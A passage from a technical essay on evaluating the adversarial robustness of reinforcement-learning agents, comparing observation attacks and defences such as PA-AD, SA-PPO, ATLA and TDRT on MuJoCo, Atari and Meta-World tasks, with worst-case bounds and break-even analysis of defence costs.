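On Ant, hundreds of adversaries per agent had missed most of the damage that PA-AD can do. On HalfCheetah, PA-AD shrinks ATLA's lead over SA-PPO from 1,778 points to 64, so a better attack can change how agents rank as well as their scores. The defences still had some value, since PA-AD brings the naive Ant agent down to −2,580, well below both defended ones.

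The learned adversary is stronger than PA-AD against some agents. It lowers the naive HalfCheetah agent's reward to −660, compared with −356 under PA-AD. The Hopper agent from PA-ATLA, which trained against PA-AD, earns 2,521 under PA-AD but only 1,529 under the learned adversary. On video games, however, PA-AD is much stronger. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, PA-AD brought a naive agent's score down to −21, while the learned adversary left it at 20 after the same number of training steps.

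Sun and colleagues rank the defended agents by average reward across five attacks, including random noise. On Ant, SA-PPO averages 2,855 but earns −1,296 under one of the five. Adding more weak attacks would raise the average without making the agent safer, so the lowest result is the relevant one for worst-case claims.

An adversary trained against one agent exploits that agent's particular mistakes, so replaying it against another agent is a weak test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents to beat fixed agents in two-player contests between simulated humanoids. Retraining an agent against such an opponent protected it from that opponent, but repeating the attack on the retrained agent produced a new opponent that beat it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for Go programs: training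 on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries. The attackers in both studies made moves in a game rather than tampering with observations, so the results are weak evidence of how far rewards would fall here. They do support training a fresh adversary against each finished agent.

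Evaluators should also use the same attack types, number of adversaries, training steps and parameter settings against the naive and the defended agent. Matching only the counts may not make the search equally effective against both. In the 2021 study, the learning rates tried against ATLA agents were close to those of the adversary used in training, while the rates tried against agents trained without an adversary were close to the agent's own. Both choices are sensible, but one may work better than the other. Plotting the lowest reward found so far against the number of adversaries tried is a simple check. If the curve for one agent is still falling when the budget runs out, its final value is a poor basis for comparison.

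### Automated search

*WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) made it clearer how much the search for an attack matters. It treats the choice of attack as a search problem with a limited number of trials. Its targets are world-model agents, which learn a predictive model of their environment and act on that model's internal states. Each candidate attack specifies an attack type, a perturbation budget, the number of optimisation steps and restarts, and several other settings. WMAttack starts from settings that worked on similar agents and tasks. A language model then proposes variations based on earlier results, and WMAttack retests the most promising candidates over more episodes.

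On 26 Atari games with the agent DreamerV3, WMAttack produced a normalised reward drop of 1.034, compared with 0.497 for a search that used feedback but no earlier cases and 0.446 for random search over the same settings. An evaluator who stopped after random search would have seen less than half of the damage that WMAttack found with the same attack types. The searches had the same evaluation budget, but random search took 73 minutes and WMAttack took 106. In an ablation on the same suite, the full WMAttack method reached only 0.665, so the size of its advantage seems to depend on the set-up.

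The most damaging attack also differed between suites. On Atari it was most often a gradient attack called APGD-CE, and on a set of simulated control tasks it was most often another, FAB. An evaluator who chose only one of them in advance would have underestimated the damage on the other suite.

Using such a tool to compare defences requires some changes. WMAttack also searches over the perturbation budget, so an evaluator would have to fix ε first; otherwise two agents could face different budgets. Its score penalises long running times and variable results, whereas a worst-case test should accept a slow attack if it does more damage. Its memory of earlier cases could also favour one side if it holds many attacks on naive agents and few on defended ones. Guo and colleagues do not claim to find the worst attack or to certify robustness, so the result remains an upper bound.

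### Several perturbation budgets

Testing at a single ε can hide a large difference between agents or even reverse their order. On the game RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues compared SA-DQN, the smoothing defence for agents that estimate the value of each action, with their own defence, RADIAL. RADIAL computes how far an attack within the budget can move each estimate, and trains the agent so that a worse action cannot overtake the chosen one. Both agents were trained with a budget of 1/255, and under PGD at that budget SA-DQN earned 44,300 and RADIAL 44,445. At 5/255, SA-DQN earned 3,350 and RADIAL 23,820.

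On HalfCheetah, whether the naive agent or SA-PPO earns more reward depends on the attack budget ε. Under the MAD attack at ε = 0.075, the naive agent earned 5,179 and SA-PPO earned 4,179. At ε = 0.15, the naive agent earned 1,484 and SA-PPO earned 4,173. Both comparisons use only MAD, which ignores reward, so a stronger attack might change the ε at which SA-PPO overtakes the naive agent.

In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) trained HalfCheetah agents against attacks of constant strength, then tested them over a range of strengths. Each agent was robust mainly near the strength it had trained with. Testing only at that strength shows the defence at its best, so an evaluation should also include weaker and stronger attacks.

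Worst-case reward cannot rise as the budget ε grows, because a larger budget allows every attack that a smaller one does. If measured reward rises by more than sampling error, the search for adversaries at the larger budget was too weak. The evaluator can fix this with little extra computation by also running the adversaries found at smaller budgets.

Schott and colleagues propose to adapt the strength of the attack during training. For each state and action, their method compares the best return achievable without an attack with the best return achievable under the worst attack. An attack preserves a share α of the difference if

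best return under the attack ≥ worst + α · (clean − worst).

With a clean value of 1,000, a worst value of 200 and α = 0.6, some policy adapted to the attack must be able to achieve a return of 680, even if the agent does not achieve it yet. In practice, a learned critic estimates these values and selects the largest permitted attack strength. This limit is meant to avoid attacks so strong that the agent cannot learn from them, such as hiding all information while it crosses a narrow bridge.

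Agents trained with α = 0.6 did better under attack than those trained with a constant or random strength, at every attack strength tested. The evidence covers only one task, with three training runs per setting. A reward-preserving attack is unsuitable as a final test, though, because it deliberately does less damage than the budget allows, and how much less varies between agents. The idea behind it does help with interpreting a sweep of attack budgets, because at a budget where no policy could do the task, all agents score badly and their scores don't show which defence is better.

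### Bounds without an attack

Attacks give an upper bound on the agent's worst-case reward. For some agents, an evaluator can also find a lower bound by computing what a network could output for any observation in B(s). Bound-propagation methods carry an interval for each input through the network's layers and produce a lower and an upper limit for each output. The true output range lies inside these limits, but the limits may be much wider.

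Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, and it estimates moving up at 5.0, staying at 4.8 and moving down at 2.0. Under any permitted false observation, these estimates stay within 4.6 to 5.4 for moving up, 4.5 to 5.1 for staying and 1.7 to 2.3 for moving down. No such observation can make the agent move down, because the upper limit for moving down (2.3) is below the lower limit for moving up (4.6). The agent might stay, because the upper limit for staying (5.1) is above that lower limit.

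The action certification rate, from the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, is the share of steps at which only one action is possible under any attack within the budget. If the rate is 100 per cent over an episode, the adversary cannot change the first action, so it cannot change the second state, and the same holds for every later step. Attacked reward therefore equals clean reward for that episode. At lower rates this argument fails at the first uncertified step, after which the agent may enter states that the evaluator never checked.

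An agent with a higher rate can earn less reward. On Freeway, SA-DQN had a rate of 1.000 and earned 30.0, while RADIAL had a rate of 0.998 and earned 33.2. A low rate also doesn't mean that an attack exists. One version of SA-DQN had a rate of 0 on Pong and still earned a perfect 21 under PGD.

Oikarinen and colleagues use the intervals to calculate rewards. Their Absolute Worst-Case Reward follows every possible action at every step and takes the lowest total reward. For a deterministic policy and environment, this is a true lower bound on worst-case reward. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions at each of 80 steps give 2⁸⁰ sequences, or about 10²⁴.

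Greedy Worst-Case Reward (GWC) follows a single sequence. At each step it finds the possible actions, takes the one the agent values least, and adds up the rewards. In the example above, it would stay. The computation grows only in proportion to episode length.

GWC can be higher or lower than the true worst-case reward, so it is not a bound. It can be too high because the action with the lowest estimated value now may not lead to the lowest total reward, and because the estimates may be wrong. It can be too low because wide intervals include actions that no permitted observation would make the agent take. Oikarinen and colleagues checked GWC against the exact calculation on short stretches of Freeway. The two agreed fully at three budgets, and at two others GWC was too high in 3 of 40 episodes. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one game and at most 80 frames at a time.

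GWC is most useful when reported alongside the reward under an attack. On RoadRunner at 1/255, SA-DQN earned 44,300 under PGD and had a GWC of 0. Its worst-case reward could lie almost anywhere between the two, and only a stronger attack or tighter intervals would narrow the range. The RADIAL agent earned 44,445 under PGD and had a GWC of 45,770, close to its clean reward of 44,495, so there is much better reason to believe its reward under PGD is near the worst case.

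A naive agent on Pong shows why a gap between the score under PGD and GWC deserves attention. The agent, trained with A3C, kept a perfect score of 21 under PGD at 3/255, yet its GWC at only 1/255 was −21. Sun and colleagues later used PA-AD to reduce the score of a naive agent trained with A2C, a closely related algorithm, to −13 with a budget about an eighth of 1/255. The two agents had different networks, so this result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that the first agent kept its perfect score because the PGD attack was weak.

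GWC requires a finite list of actions, so it cannot be used on the walking tasks. Interval methods can bound how far an attack moves each action in those tasks, but they do not directly bound the reward. The general bound linking changes in action to reward is too loose to be useful at ordinary attack budgets, so attacks remain the main evidence for these agents.

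## Measuring performance on the adversary's task

An agent's own task comes with the reward function used to train it. For the adversary's task, the evaluator must choose a goal and a way to score it, and the choice can determine whether a defence appears effective. In Yamabe and colleagues' Meta-World experiments, compared with the naive agent, adversarial training with ATLA lowered the adversary-task return under the best attack only from 4,505 to 4,270 when the goal was to close a window, but from 4,268 to 532 when the goal was to pull a handle.

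### Choosing a task and a reward function

The adversary's task is easy to choose in a benchmark that has pairs of opposite tasks. All Meta-World tasks use 39 numbers for the observation and four for the action, so a policy trained to open a window can also act in the window-closing task, which has its own reward function. The window must start open for the arm to close it, so the evaluator should record the starting positions used in the attack and measure the floor for adversary-task reward from those positions.

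The evaluator needs the reward function for scoring, but an attacker may use other information. Targeted PGD uses a target policy and the agent's network. BIA needs only demonstrations of the target behaviour. It trains a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D(s, a) that a state and action came from the attacked agent rather than the demonstrations. The adversary's reward at each step is −log D(s, a), so it learns to alter the observations until the agent's behaviour is hard to distinguish from the demonstrations. Another version compares successive states and does not use the agent's actions. Yamabe and colleagues used 20 demonstration episodes, and four worked almost as well.

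Poor demonstrations can make an agent look robust. The attacked agent earned 777 when the demonstrations came from a window-closing policy that earned 803, and 3,962 when they came from a fully trained policy that earned 4,543. An evaluator who uses an imitation attack should therefore report the target reward of the policy it imitates.

When no reward function or demonstration is available, RAT can learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short clips. In the scored experiments, however, Bai and colleagues replaced the people with a script that preferred the clip with the higher total true reward. The script supplied 1,000 to 7,000 labels for each opposite task, and 9,000 for each task in which the adversary wanted the arm to take an object to within 5 centimetres of a place far from the intended one. People would make mistakes that the script does not, so the results may overstate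 how well the method would work with human labels.

An agent may satisfy a learned reward without doing what the adversary wanted, so the evaluator should score it in some other way. Bai and colleagues used the object's final position. Under RAT, their agents performed the opposite task in 77.5 to 99 per cent of episodes, depending on the task. Under a learned adversary that received the true reward, they did so in 1.1 to 81 per cent.

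That baseline may have been weak. It succeeded in 8 per cent of episodes on each of the two door tasks, whereas the same kind of adversary reached 46 and 68 per cent in the experiments of Yamabe and colleagues. The two studies trained their agents with different algorithms, which may explain some of the gap.

RAT also made a HalfCheetah agent run backwards and hold a push-up position. No standard reward function exists for the push-up, and the evidence for it is a set of pictures. These show that the attack is possible, but comparing defences requires a score.

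A report should also state which reward function its scores measure. Bai and colleagues compare defended agents by "average episode rewards" under attack without naming the reward function. They conclude that the agents trained against RAT are more robust because they earn more, so the rewards are presumably for the agents' own tasks. They also conclude that RAT is the stronger attack on defended agents. But if lower rewards mean a stronger attack, RAT is the strongest of three attacks in only 5 of the table's 16 rows, and assuming that higher rewards mean a stronger attack hardly improves the support for their conclusion.

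Because the defender does not know what the adversary wants, testing on one task is not enough. A result on window-closing, for example, does not show how the agent would do on other tasks. More tasks take more computation, though, because the evaluator must train new adversaries for every agent and task. Yamabe and colleagues report training times of 3.6 to 6.2 hours for each of their four trained attacks, or about 20 hours per agent. At that rate, ten tasks with seven agents each would take about 1,400 hours on one high-end processor, not counting any search over training settings.

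### Six attacks on the naive agents

Yamabe and colleagues used ten tasks in five opposite pairs, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and 50 episodes per result. The next table gives the naive agents' returns on the adversary's task. The learned adversary and PA-AD both received the adversary's reward function.

| Adversary's task | Target reward | Random noise | Targeted PGD | Learned adversary | PA-AD | BIA | BIA, states only |
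|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 4,543 | 947 | 1,666 | 4,505 | 4,255 | 3,962 | 4,036 |
| window-open | 4,508 | 322 | 515 | 506 | 493 | 566 | 557 |
| drawer-close | 4,868 | 1,069 | 2,891 | 4,658 | 3,768 | 4,760 | 4,626 |
| drawer-open | 4,713 | 841 | 953 | 1,499 | 1,607 | 1,556 | 1,445 |
| faucet-close | 4,754 | 897 | 1,092 | 3,409 | 1,241 | 3,316 | 3,041 |
| faucet-open | 4,544 | 1,372 | 2,541 | 1,448 | 1,420 | 3,031 | 2,718 |
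| handle-press-side | 4,546 | 1,865 | 1,994 | 4,625 | 4,726 | 4,631 | 4,627 |
| handle-pull-side | 4,442 | 1,426 | 2,198 | 3,617 | 2,065 | 4,268 | 4,193 |
| door-lock | 3,845 | 589 | 640 | 1,937 | 763 | 2,043 | 1,906 |
| door-unlock | 4,690 | 391 | 531 | 3,421 | 3,295 | 3,336 | 3,123 |

BIA with actions was the strongest attack on five tasks, the learned adversary on three and PA-AD on two, so no single attack would have been enough. On faucet-open, the learned adversary was trained on the same reward the table reports, yet it did little better than random noise, while BIA reached twice the learned adversary's return. A higher return was therefore possible within the attack budget, and the learned adversary's training must have failed to find the behaviour that achieves it.

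Results also differed greatly between the two directions of the same task pair. An attack could make a window-opening agent close the window almost perfectly, but the best attack on a window-closing agent reached only 13 per cent of the target reward. Yamabe and colleagues attribute the low returns on window-open, drawer-open and door-lock to a larger difference between the agent's usual behaviour and the target behaviour. Tasks like these are a poor test of a defence, because even the naive agent resists the attack. An evaluator can identify them by attacking naive agents first, and should settle the list of tasks before testing any defended agent.

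The results also depend on the type of observation. In a small MiniGrid maze with image observations, the researchers attacked a deliberately undertrained agent to raise its return. The naive agent earned 0.37 without an attack, and the target policy earned 0.96. BIA raised the agent's return to 0.48 and the learned adversary raised it to 0.50, whereas PA-AD, which uses the agent's network, raised it to 0.92. The normalised gain is 0.19 for BIA and 0.93 for PA-AD, so a study that used only BIA on images would have missed most of the vulnerability.

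### Six defences under their best attack

The researchers then ran the same six attacks on six kinds of defended agent. Lower returns are better for the defender. Numbers in brackets are higher returns that appear in the complete results but not in the published summary of best attacks.

| Adversary's task | Naive | ATLA | PA-ATLA | RAD | WocaR | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| window-close | 4,505 | 4,270 (4,378) | 4,041 | 4,261 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
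| window-open | 566 | 586 | 671 | 501 | 295 | 272 | 254 |
| drawer-close | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,588 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| drawer-open | 1,556 (1,607) | 1,158 | 954 | 736 | 579 | 403 | 378 |
| faucet-close | 3,409 | 4,108 | 4,012 | 2,235 | 2,829 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
| faucet-open | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,358 (2,832) | 4,254 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| handle-press-side | 4,726 | 4,302 | 3,318 | 2,375 | 3,042 | 1,888 | 1,928 (4,067) |
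| handle-pull-side | 4,268 | 532 (534) | 512 | 1,086 | 33 | 10 | 7 (30) |
| door-lock | 2,043 | 1,020 | 992 | 712 | 562 | 478 (482) | 487 |
| door-unlock | 3,421 | 3,277 | 2,806 | 2,743 | 1,073 | 787 | 691 (712) |

Most of the eight discrepancies are too small to matter. The exception is TDRT on handle-press-side, where the summary gives 1,928 but the learned adversary reached 4,067. Unless 4,067 is itself a misprint, TDRT gave little protection on this task and did worse than every other defence except ATLA.

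The main pattern holds after the corrections. SA-PPO or TDRT, the two plain smoothing defences, has the lowest return in every row. WocaR, which combines smoothing with a worst-case estimate of the agent's own reward, has a lower return than both forms of adversarial training on eight of the ten tasks. The figures for RAD need some caution because its code was not public and Yamabe and colleagues wrote their own version.

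The choice of attack also affects the results for defended agents. When the adversary's task was to close the window, SA-PPO's return was only 21 under BIA, but 478 under random noise and 485 under the learned adversary. An evaluator who used only BIA would have overstated SA-PPO's lead over the other defences. The researchers suggest that when the adversary can hardly change the agent's behaviour, imitation gives it too little to learn from, whereas with a reward function it can still learn which small changes help.

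### Why adversarial training helped on some tasks

In their conference slides, Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training "ineffective here". They say it prepares an agent only for the attack used in training, which is designed to lower the agent's own reward, whereas a behaviour-targeted adversary chooses its goal independently of that reward.

ATLA's results are more mixed. Based on the highest return in each cell, ATLA did worse than the naive agent on four tasks and less than 10 per cent better on three. It reduced the adversary's return by 28 per cent on drawer-open, 50 per cent on door-lock and 87 per cent on handle-pull-side. On handle-pull-side, random noise alone produced a return of 482 against ATLA and the strongest attack produced 534, so the attacks achieved barely more than noise did.

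The independence of the two rewards cannot fully explain the failures either. Under attack, the ATLA agent that learned to open a window earned 4,378 for closing one, close to the target reward. Closing a window probably earns very little under the window-opening reward, since the naive window-closing agent gets only 322 on that reward under random noise. The attack must therefore have destroyed most of the ATLA agent's own return, which was 4,169 without an attack. A defence that protected the agent's own reward against every adversary within the budget would have stopped this attack.

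More likely, the adversary in ATLA's training never found this way of doing damage. That agrees with the researchers' point about anticipated attacks, but it would mean that the quality of the training adversary matters more than the difference in goals. Recording the agent's own return in the same attacked episodes would test this explanation.

Some of ATLA's bad results may also come from poor attacks on the naive agent. On faucet-open, PA-AD reached 4,383 against ATLA and only 1,420 against the naive agent. ATLA may have made the agent easier to steer, or PA-AD may have trained badly against the naive agent.

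Opposite tasks are a limited test because success for the adversary usually means failure for the agent. They do not test the case in which an adversary slows down a car that still arrives safely. A defence built around the agent's own reward helps least in that case, so an evaluation should include at least one adversary goal that the agent can fulfil while still completing its own task.

### A separate floor for every agent

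The complete Meta-World results also omit the floor, but they give every agent's return under random noise. It is tempting to use one of these returns as a stand-in for all agents. The naive window-opening agent earned 947 for closing the window under random noise. With 947 as the floor, the normalised gain of the best attack on the naive agent is

(4,505 − 947) / (4,543 − 947) = 0.99,

and for TDRT it is

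(482 − 947) / (4,543 − 947) = −0.13.

The negative value is misleading because 947 is the naive agent's reward, while TDRT earned only 422 under random noise. The table below compares the two calculations.

| Agent | Return under best attack | Own return under noise | Normalised gain, floor 947 | Normalised gain, own noise as floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 4,505 | 947 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ATLA | 4,378 | 1,706 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
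| SA-PPO | 485 | 478 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| TDRT | 482 | 422 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

The choice of floor hardly affects the scores of agents that the attack controls almost completely, but it can change the sign of a well-defended agent's score. Even an agent's own result under noise only approximates the true floor, because noise changes the agent's behaviour and can push its return above or below that floor.

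On other tasks, subtracting the agent's own noise result changes how good a defence looks. Under the best attack on faucet-close, SA-PPO earned 1,559, which is 46 per cent of the naive agent's 3,409. But SA-PPO already earned 1,253 under noise, so the attack added only 306, compared with 2,512 for the naive agent. On handle-press-side, the subtraction makes the defence look worse. The learned adversary added 3,365 to TDRT's noise result, while the best attack on the naive agent added 2,861.

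Measuring the true floor takes little compute because no adversary needs training. For naive agents, pairs of opposite tasks save some of this work if both tasks start from the same positions, because one measurement can then be used twice. For example, the window-opening agent's return for closing is the floor when an adversary tries to make that agent close the window. It is also what the target policy earns on the agent's own task when the adversary tries to make a window-closing agent open the window.

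### Matching clean rewards to attack results

Yamabe and colleagues also publish a table of clean rewards with rows labelled only "Task", which could mean the task the agent learned or the task the adversary wants. The complete results show that it means the adversary's task. In the row where the adversary wants the window closed, the naive agent has a clean reward of 4,508 ± 121, exactly the published target reward for opening a window. The other rows match in the same way, except for a one-point difference on drawer-close. The clean reward next to "window-close" therefore belongs to an agent that opens windows.

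The paper reports that TDRT improves clean reward by 28.2 per cent on average. This figure is the same under either reading, but individual conclusions differ. SA-PPO has a clean reward of 2,156 in the drawer-close row and 4,161 in the drawer-open row. The SA-PPO agent that earned 4 when an adversary tried to make it close the drawer has a clean reward of 2,156, less than half of the naive agent's 4,714. Under the wrong reading, its clean reward would be 4,161, and robustness would seem to have reduced it only slightly.

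### The drawer that TDRT could not keep open

TDRT gave no measurable protection on drawer-close, contrary to the paper's claim that both TDRT and SA-PPO achieve superior robustness "in all tasks". Under the best attack, the TDRT agent earned 4,860 for closing the drawer, more than the naive agent's 4,760 and only 8 points below the target reward.

The SA-PPO agent had lost much of its ability to open the drawer, so its return of 4 is weaker evidence of complete protection than it appears. Results for different strengths of the smoothing penalty, λ, show that this loss was abrupt.

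| λ | SA-PPO, clean reward | SA-PPO, best attack | TDRT, clean reward | TDRT, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4,709 | 4,792 | 4,610 | 4,660 |
| 0.1 | 4,129 | 4,809 | 4,398 | 4,592 |
| 0.2 | 2,183 | 5 | 4,442 | 4,890 |
| 0.3 | 2,156 | 4 | 4,237 | 4,860 |
| 0.5 | 1,952 | 4 | 4,184 | 4,592 |

When λ rose from 0.1 to 0.2, SA-PPO went from fully vulnerable to apparently immune, and its clean reward fell by almost half. No setting of either method both stopped the attack and kept the clean reward above 2,200. Yamabe and colleagues conclude from the experiment that TDRT can stay robust without losing performance, which holds for the other three tasks but not for this one.

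Even the return of 4 is hard to interpret. Random noise gave the agent a return of 3, so the attacks added almost nothing. The agent may have learned to keep opening the drawer whatever it observes, or its movements may have become so limited that it often does neither task. Success rates on both tasks, with and without an attack, would help to distinguish these two cases.

### A bound that holds for any goal

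The theory behind TDRT explains why smoothing can help against an adversary whose goal the defender does not know. Let G be the adversary's gain, and let κₜ measure how much the attack changes the agent's choice of action at step t:

κₜ = E[ D_KL( π(· | s) ‖ (π∘ν)(· | s) ) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. The average is over the states that the agent reaches at step t without an attack. For ordinary discounted returns, the theorem of Yamabe and colleagues then reads

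[ (1 − γ) · G / (√2 · R̄) ]² ≤ Σ γᵗκₜ / (1 − γ),

where the sum runs over all steps and R̄ is a limit on the adversary's reward per step.

The printed theorem has no factor (1 − γ) on the left because the proof uses returns that are already scaled by it. The discount factor γ must lie between 0 and 1. The theorem only requires R̄ to be an upper bound on R_adv, but the proof also requires it to bound the size of negative rewards. The divergence must also be finite, since otherwise the bound is vacuous.

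The proof has three steps. The agent's return depends on how often it visits each state-action pair, so the gain is at most R̄ times the total change in those frequencies, after scaling. Pinsker's inequality bounds that change in terms of a divergence between the two sets of frequencies. The last step bounds this divergence by adding up the changes in the agent's choices at every step, including their effect on later states.

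The result depends on the adversary's reward function only through R̄, so a defender who makes every κₜ small limits the gain for every goal with the same R̄. Policy smoothing is meant to do this.

The factor γᵗ gives early steps more weight. Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors at step 0, and the adversary earns R̄ at every step if the agent goes right and nothing if it goes left. An attack raises the probability of going right from 0.5 to 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the adversary's expected return rises by 0.1 × 100 × R̄ = 10R̄. If the agent makes the same choice at step 100 and the rewards start only then, the increase is about 3.7R̄. A late change matters less because it affects only the remaining steps, which are discounted more heavily.

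The bound is loose in the same example. Here κ₀ is about 0.020 and every other κₜ is zero, so the theorem limits the gain to about 202R̄. The actual gain is 10R̄, and no policy could earn more than 100R̄ in total. The theorem gives a reason to try smoothing, but it does not certify the agents in the experiments. Yamabe and colleagues acknowledge that TDRT has no certified guarantee.

The bound also discounts late rewards, while the published tables add up episode rewards without a discount. TDRT reduces its penalty at late steps, when an adversary can still collect full reward in the test. This may be why TDRT failed on drawer-close and SA-PPO, whose penalty stays constant, did not. SA-PPO's low clean reward is another possible reason. An evaluator could investigate by training adversaries that can alter observations only after a given step and comparing how much each gains against the two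 agents.

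## Clean reward and the price of a defence

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Hopper with an attack at every training step. Its clean reward was 6.1, and the strongest of five attacks lowered that to 3.6, an own-task loss of 2.5 points. The naive agent lost 2,434 points. Although the agent trained under attack can hardly hop, it is almost a thousand times as robust as the naive agent if judged by loss alone.

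The results on the other two tasks showed the same pattern. In one of them, Humanoid, the agent controls a human-like body and observes 376 numbers. The last two columns are recalculations.

| Task | Agent | Clean reward | Lowest attacked reward | Own-task loss | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Naive | 3,168 | 734 | 2,434 | 23% |
| Hopper | Trained under attack | 6.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |
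| Walker2d | Naive | 4,620 | 914 | 3,706 | 20% |
| Walker2d | Trained under attack | −113 | −114.5 | 1.5 | 101% |
| Humanoid | Naive | 5,271 | 884 | 4,387 | 17% |
| Humanoid | Trained under attack | 141 | 113 | 29 | 80% |

Even after dividing by the clean reward, the useless agents still look better than the naive ones. On Walker2d, both rewards are negative, so their ratio makes the attack appear to have improved the agent. Only the reward levels themselves show how the agents performed.

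If an agent performs poorly even without an attack, a low attacked reward on its own task is enough to reveal the problem. Adversary-task reward doesn't reveal it, because a robot arm that hardly moves will also fail to open a window for the adversary. An evaluator who ranks agents by adversary-task reward should therefore set a minimum clean reward before running any attack and exclude every agent that falls below it.

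Training against an attack does not always cause this collapse. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained a Hopper agent against the critic attack with the same perturbation budget, and its clean reward was 2,755.

### Why a defence can lower clean reward

Smoothing restricts the policies an agent can use. Suppose a car is equally likely to face a gap of 20 metres, where it should brake, or a gap of 24 metres, where it should not. The right action earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one earns 0. An adversary can make either gap look like the other. A naive agent that always chooses the right action for the gap it observes earns 1 without an attack and 0 under the worst attack.

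If a smoothing penalty keeps the two braking probabilities within 0.2 of each other, the best the agent can do is brake with probability 0.6 at 20 metres and 0.4 at 24. It earns 0.6 without an attack and 0.4 under the worst one, so each point of reward it gains under attack lowers its clean reward by a point. Clean reward falls because two situations within the attack budget of each other require different actions. Smoothing doesn't reduce clean reward where neighbouring situations require the same action. A larger budget makes more situations neighbours, so it usually makes the conflict worse.

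Yamabe and colleagues argue that SA-PPO loses clean reward because of this kind of restriction. In their view, a penalty of constant strength restricts the policy more than necessary late in an episode, which is why the penalty in TDRT fades.

If an adversary alters every observation during adversarial training, the agent learns to maximise its reward under that adversary, and nothing in its objective favours good behaviour on true observations. The adversary also makes learning harder. Zhang and colleagues found that ATLA sometimes needed a stronger incentive to explore, and on three of their four tasks they trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the naive agents. The ATLA agents without a memory still had clean rewards 14 to 30 per cent below those of the naive agents.

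### Why clean reward sometimes rises

The best policy under a restriction cannot earn more reward than the best policy without one. But training rarely finds the best policy, and a restriction can make a good one easier to find. On Humanoid, the two versions of SA-PPO in the 2020 paper had clean rewards of 6,624 and 6,401, compared with 5,271 for the naive agent. With DDPG, another training algorithm, smoothing raised clean reward from 1,487 to as much as 2,254 on Ant and from 1,870 to as much as 4,540 on Walker2d.

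Zhang and colleagues link these improvements to the relatively large number of observed values in such tasks. This can't be the whole explanation, because SA-PPO cut the clean reward on HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 3,632 in the 2021 experiments, and HalfCheetah has as many observed values as Walker2d. A weak naive agent may explain more. On Walker2d, the naive DDPG agent earned 1,870 and the naive PPO agent earned 4,620, so the DDPG agent had plenty of room to improve.

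The effect of extra training can also be mistaken for a benefit of the defence. Among agents with a memory, ATLA had a higher clean reward than its naive counterpart on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, the three tasks on which ATLA trained for longer. On Ant, where both trained for 10 million steps, ATLA's clean reward was slightly lower (5,612 against 5,696). Four tasks are too few to show that longer training caused the higher rewards, and it did not have this effect on agents without a memory.

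### The break-even share of attacked episodes

When a defence lowers clean reward and raises attacked reward, whether it pays depends on how often attacks occur. Let C be an agent's clean reward, A its attacked reward and p the share of episodes in which someone attacks it. Its average reward is then

(1 − p) · C + p · A.

The naive agent N and the defended agent D earn the same average when

(1 − p) · (C_N − C_D) = p · (A_D − A_N).

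The first difference is the clean loss and the second is the attacked gain. Both compare two agents, unlike the own-task loss. Solving for p gives the break-even share:

p* = clean loss / (clean loss + attacked gain).

In the car example, both differences are 0.4, so the smoothed agent is worth having only if attacks affect more than half of all episodes.

Yamabe and colleagues publish suitable figures for three walking tasks under a reward-minimising attack. Unlike in their experiment with moderate-speed agents, all the agents here trained to full performance, so a difference in clean reward can count as an effect of the defence. The last three columns are recalculations.

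| Task | Agent | Clean reward | Attacked reward | Clean loss | Attacked gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Naive | 4,720 | 850 | | | |
| Ant | SA-PPO | 4,268 | 3,318 | 452 | 2,468 | 15% |
| Ant | TDRT | 4,612 | 3,206 | 108 | 2,356 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | Naive | 3,680 | 160 | | | |
| HalfCheetah | SA-PPO | 2,963 | 2,826 | 717 | 2,666 | 21% |
| HalfCheetah | TDRT | 3,577 | 2,981 | 103 | 2,821 | 4% |
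| Hopper | Naive | 3,290 | 820 | | | |
| Hopper | SA-PPO | 3,198 | 1,579 | 92 | 759 | 11% |
| Hopper | TDRT | 3,214 | 1,345 | 76 | 525 | 13% |

The same formula can compare two defences. On Ant, SA-PPO earns 112 more reward than TDRT under attack and 344 less without an attack, so it is the better choice only if attacks affect more than 75 per cent of episodes. TDRT is best between 4 and 75 per cent, and the naive agent is best below 4 per cent. On HalfCheetah, TDRT earns more than SA-PPO both with and without an attack, so it is the better of the two however often attacks occur.

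On Hopper, SA-PPO has the lower break-even share, but the evidence for this ranking is weak. The two defended agents' clean rewards differ by 16 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 27 with 50 episodes per agent. The break-even share is also uncertain when the clean loss is small. For TDRT on Ant, the clean loss of 108 has a standard error of about 48, which gives a break-even share anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent. Differences between training runs add to the uncertainty.

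Easy tasks can hide the loss of clean reward that a defence causes. In two small MiniGrid mazes, the naive agent, SA-PPO and TDRT all had clean rewards of 0.92 or 0.93. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that the agents were close to the highest possible reward, which left little room for a difference.

If the defended agent does better than the naive agent both with and without an attack, no calculation is needed to choose between them. The same is true if it does worse in both cases, as the 2021 Hopper agent trained against the critic attack did.

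### What the break-even share depends on

The attacked rewards in the formula come from the strongest attack the evaluator found, but real attackers may be weaker. The next table therefore recalculates the break-even share for SA-PPO on HalfCheetah separately for each attack, using the 2021 results of Zhang and colleagues. The clean rewards are 7,117 for the naive agent and 3,632 for SA-PPO.

| Attack | Naive | SA-PPO | Break-even share |
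|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 | Never |
| Critic | 5,761 | 3,589 | Never |
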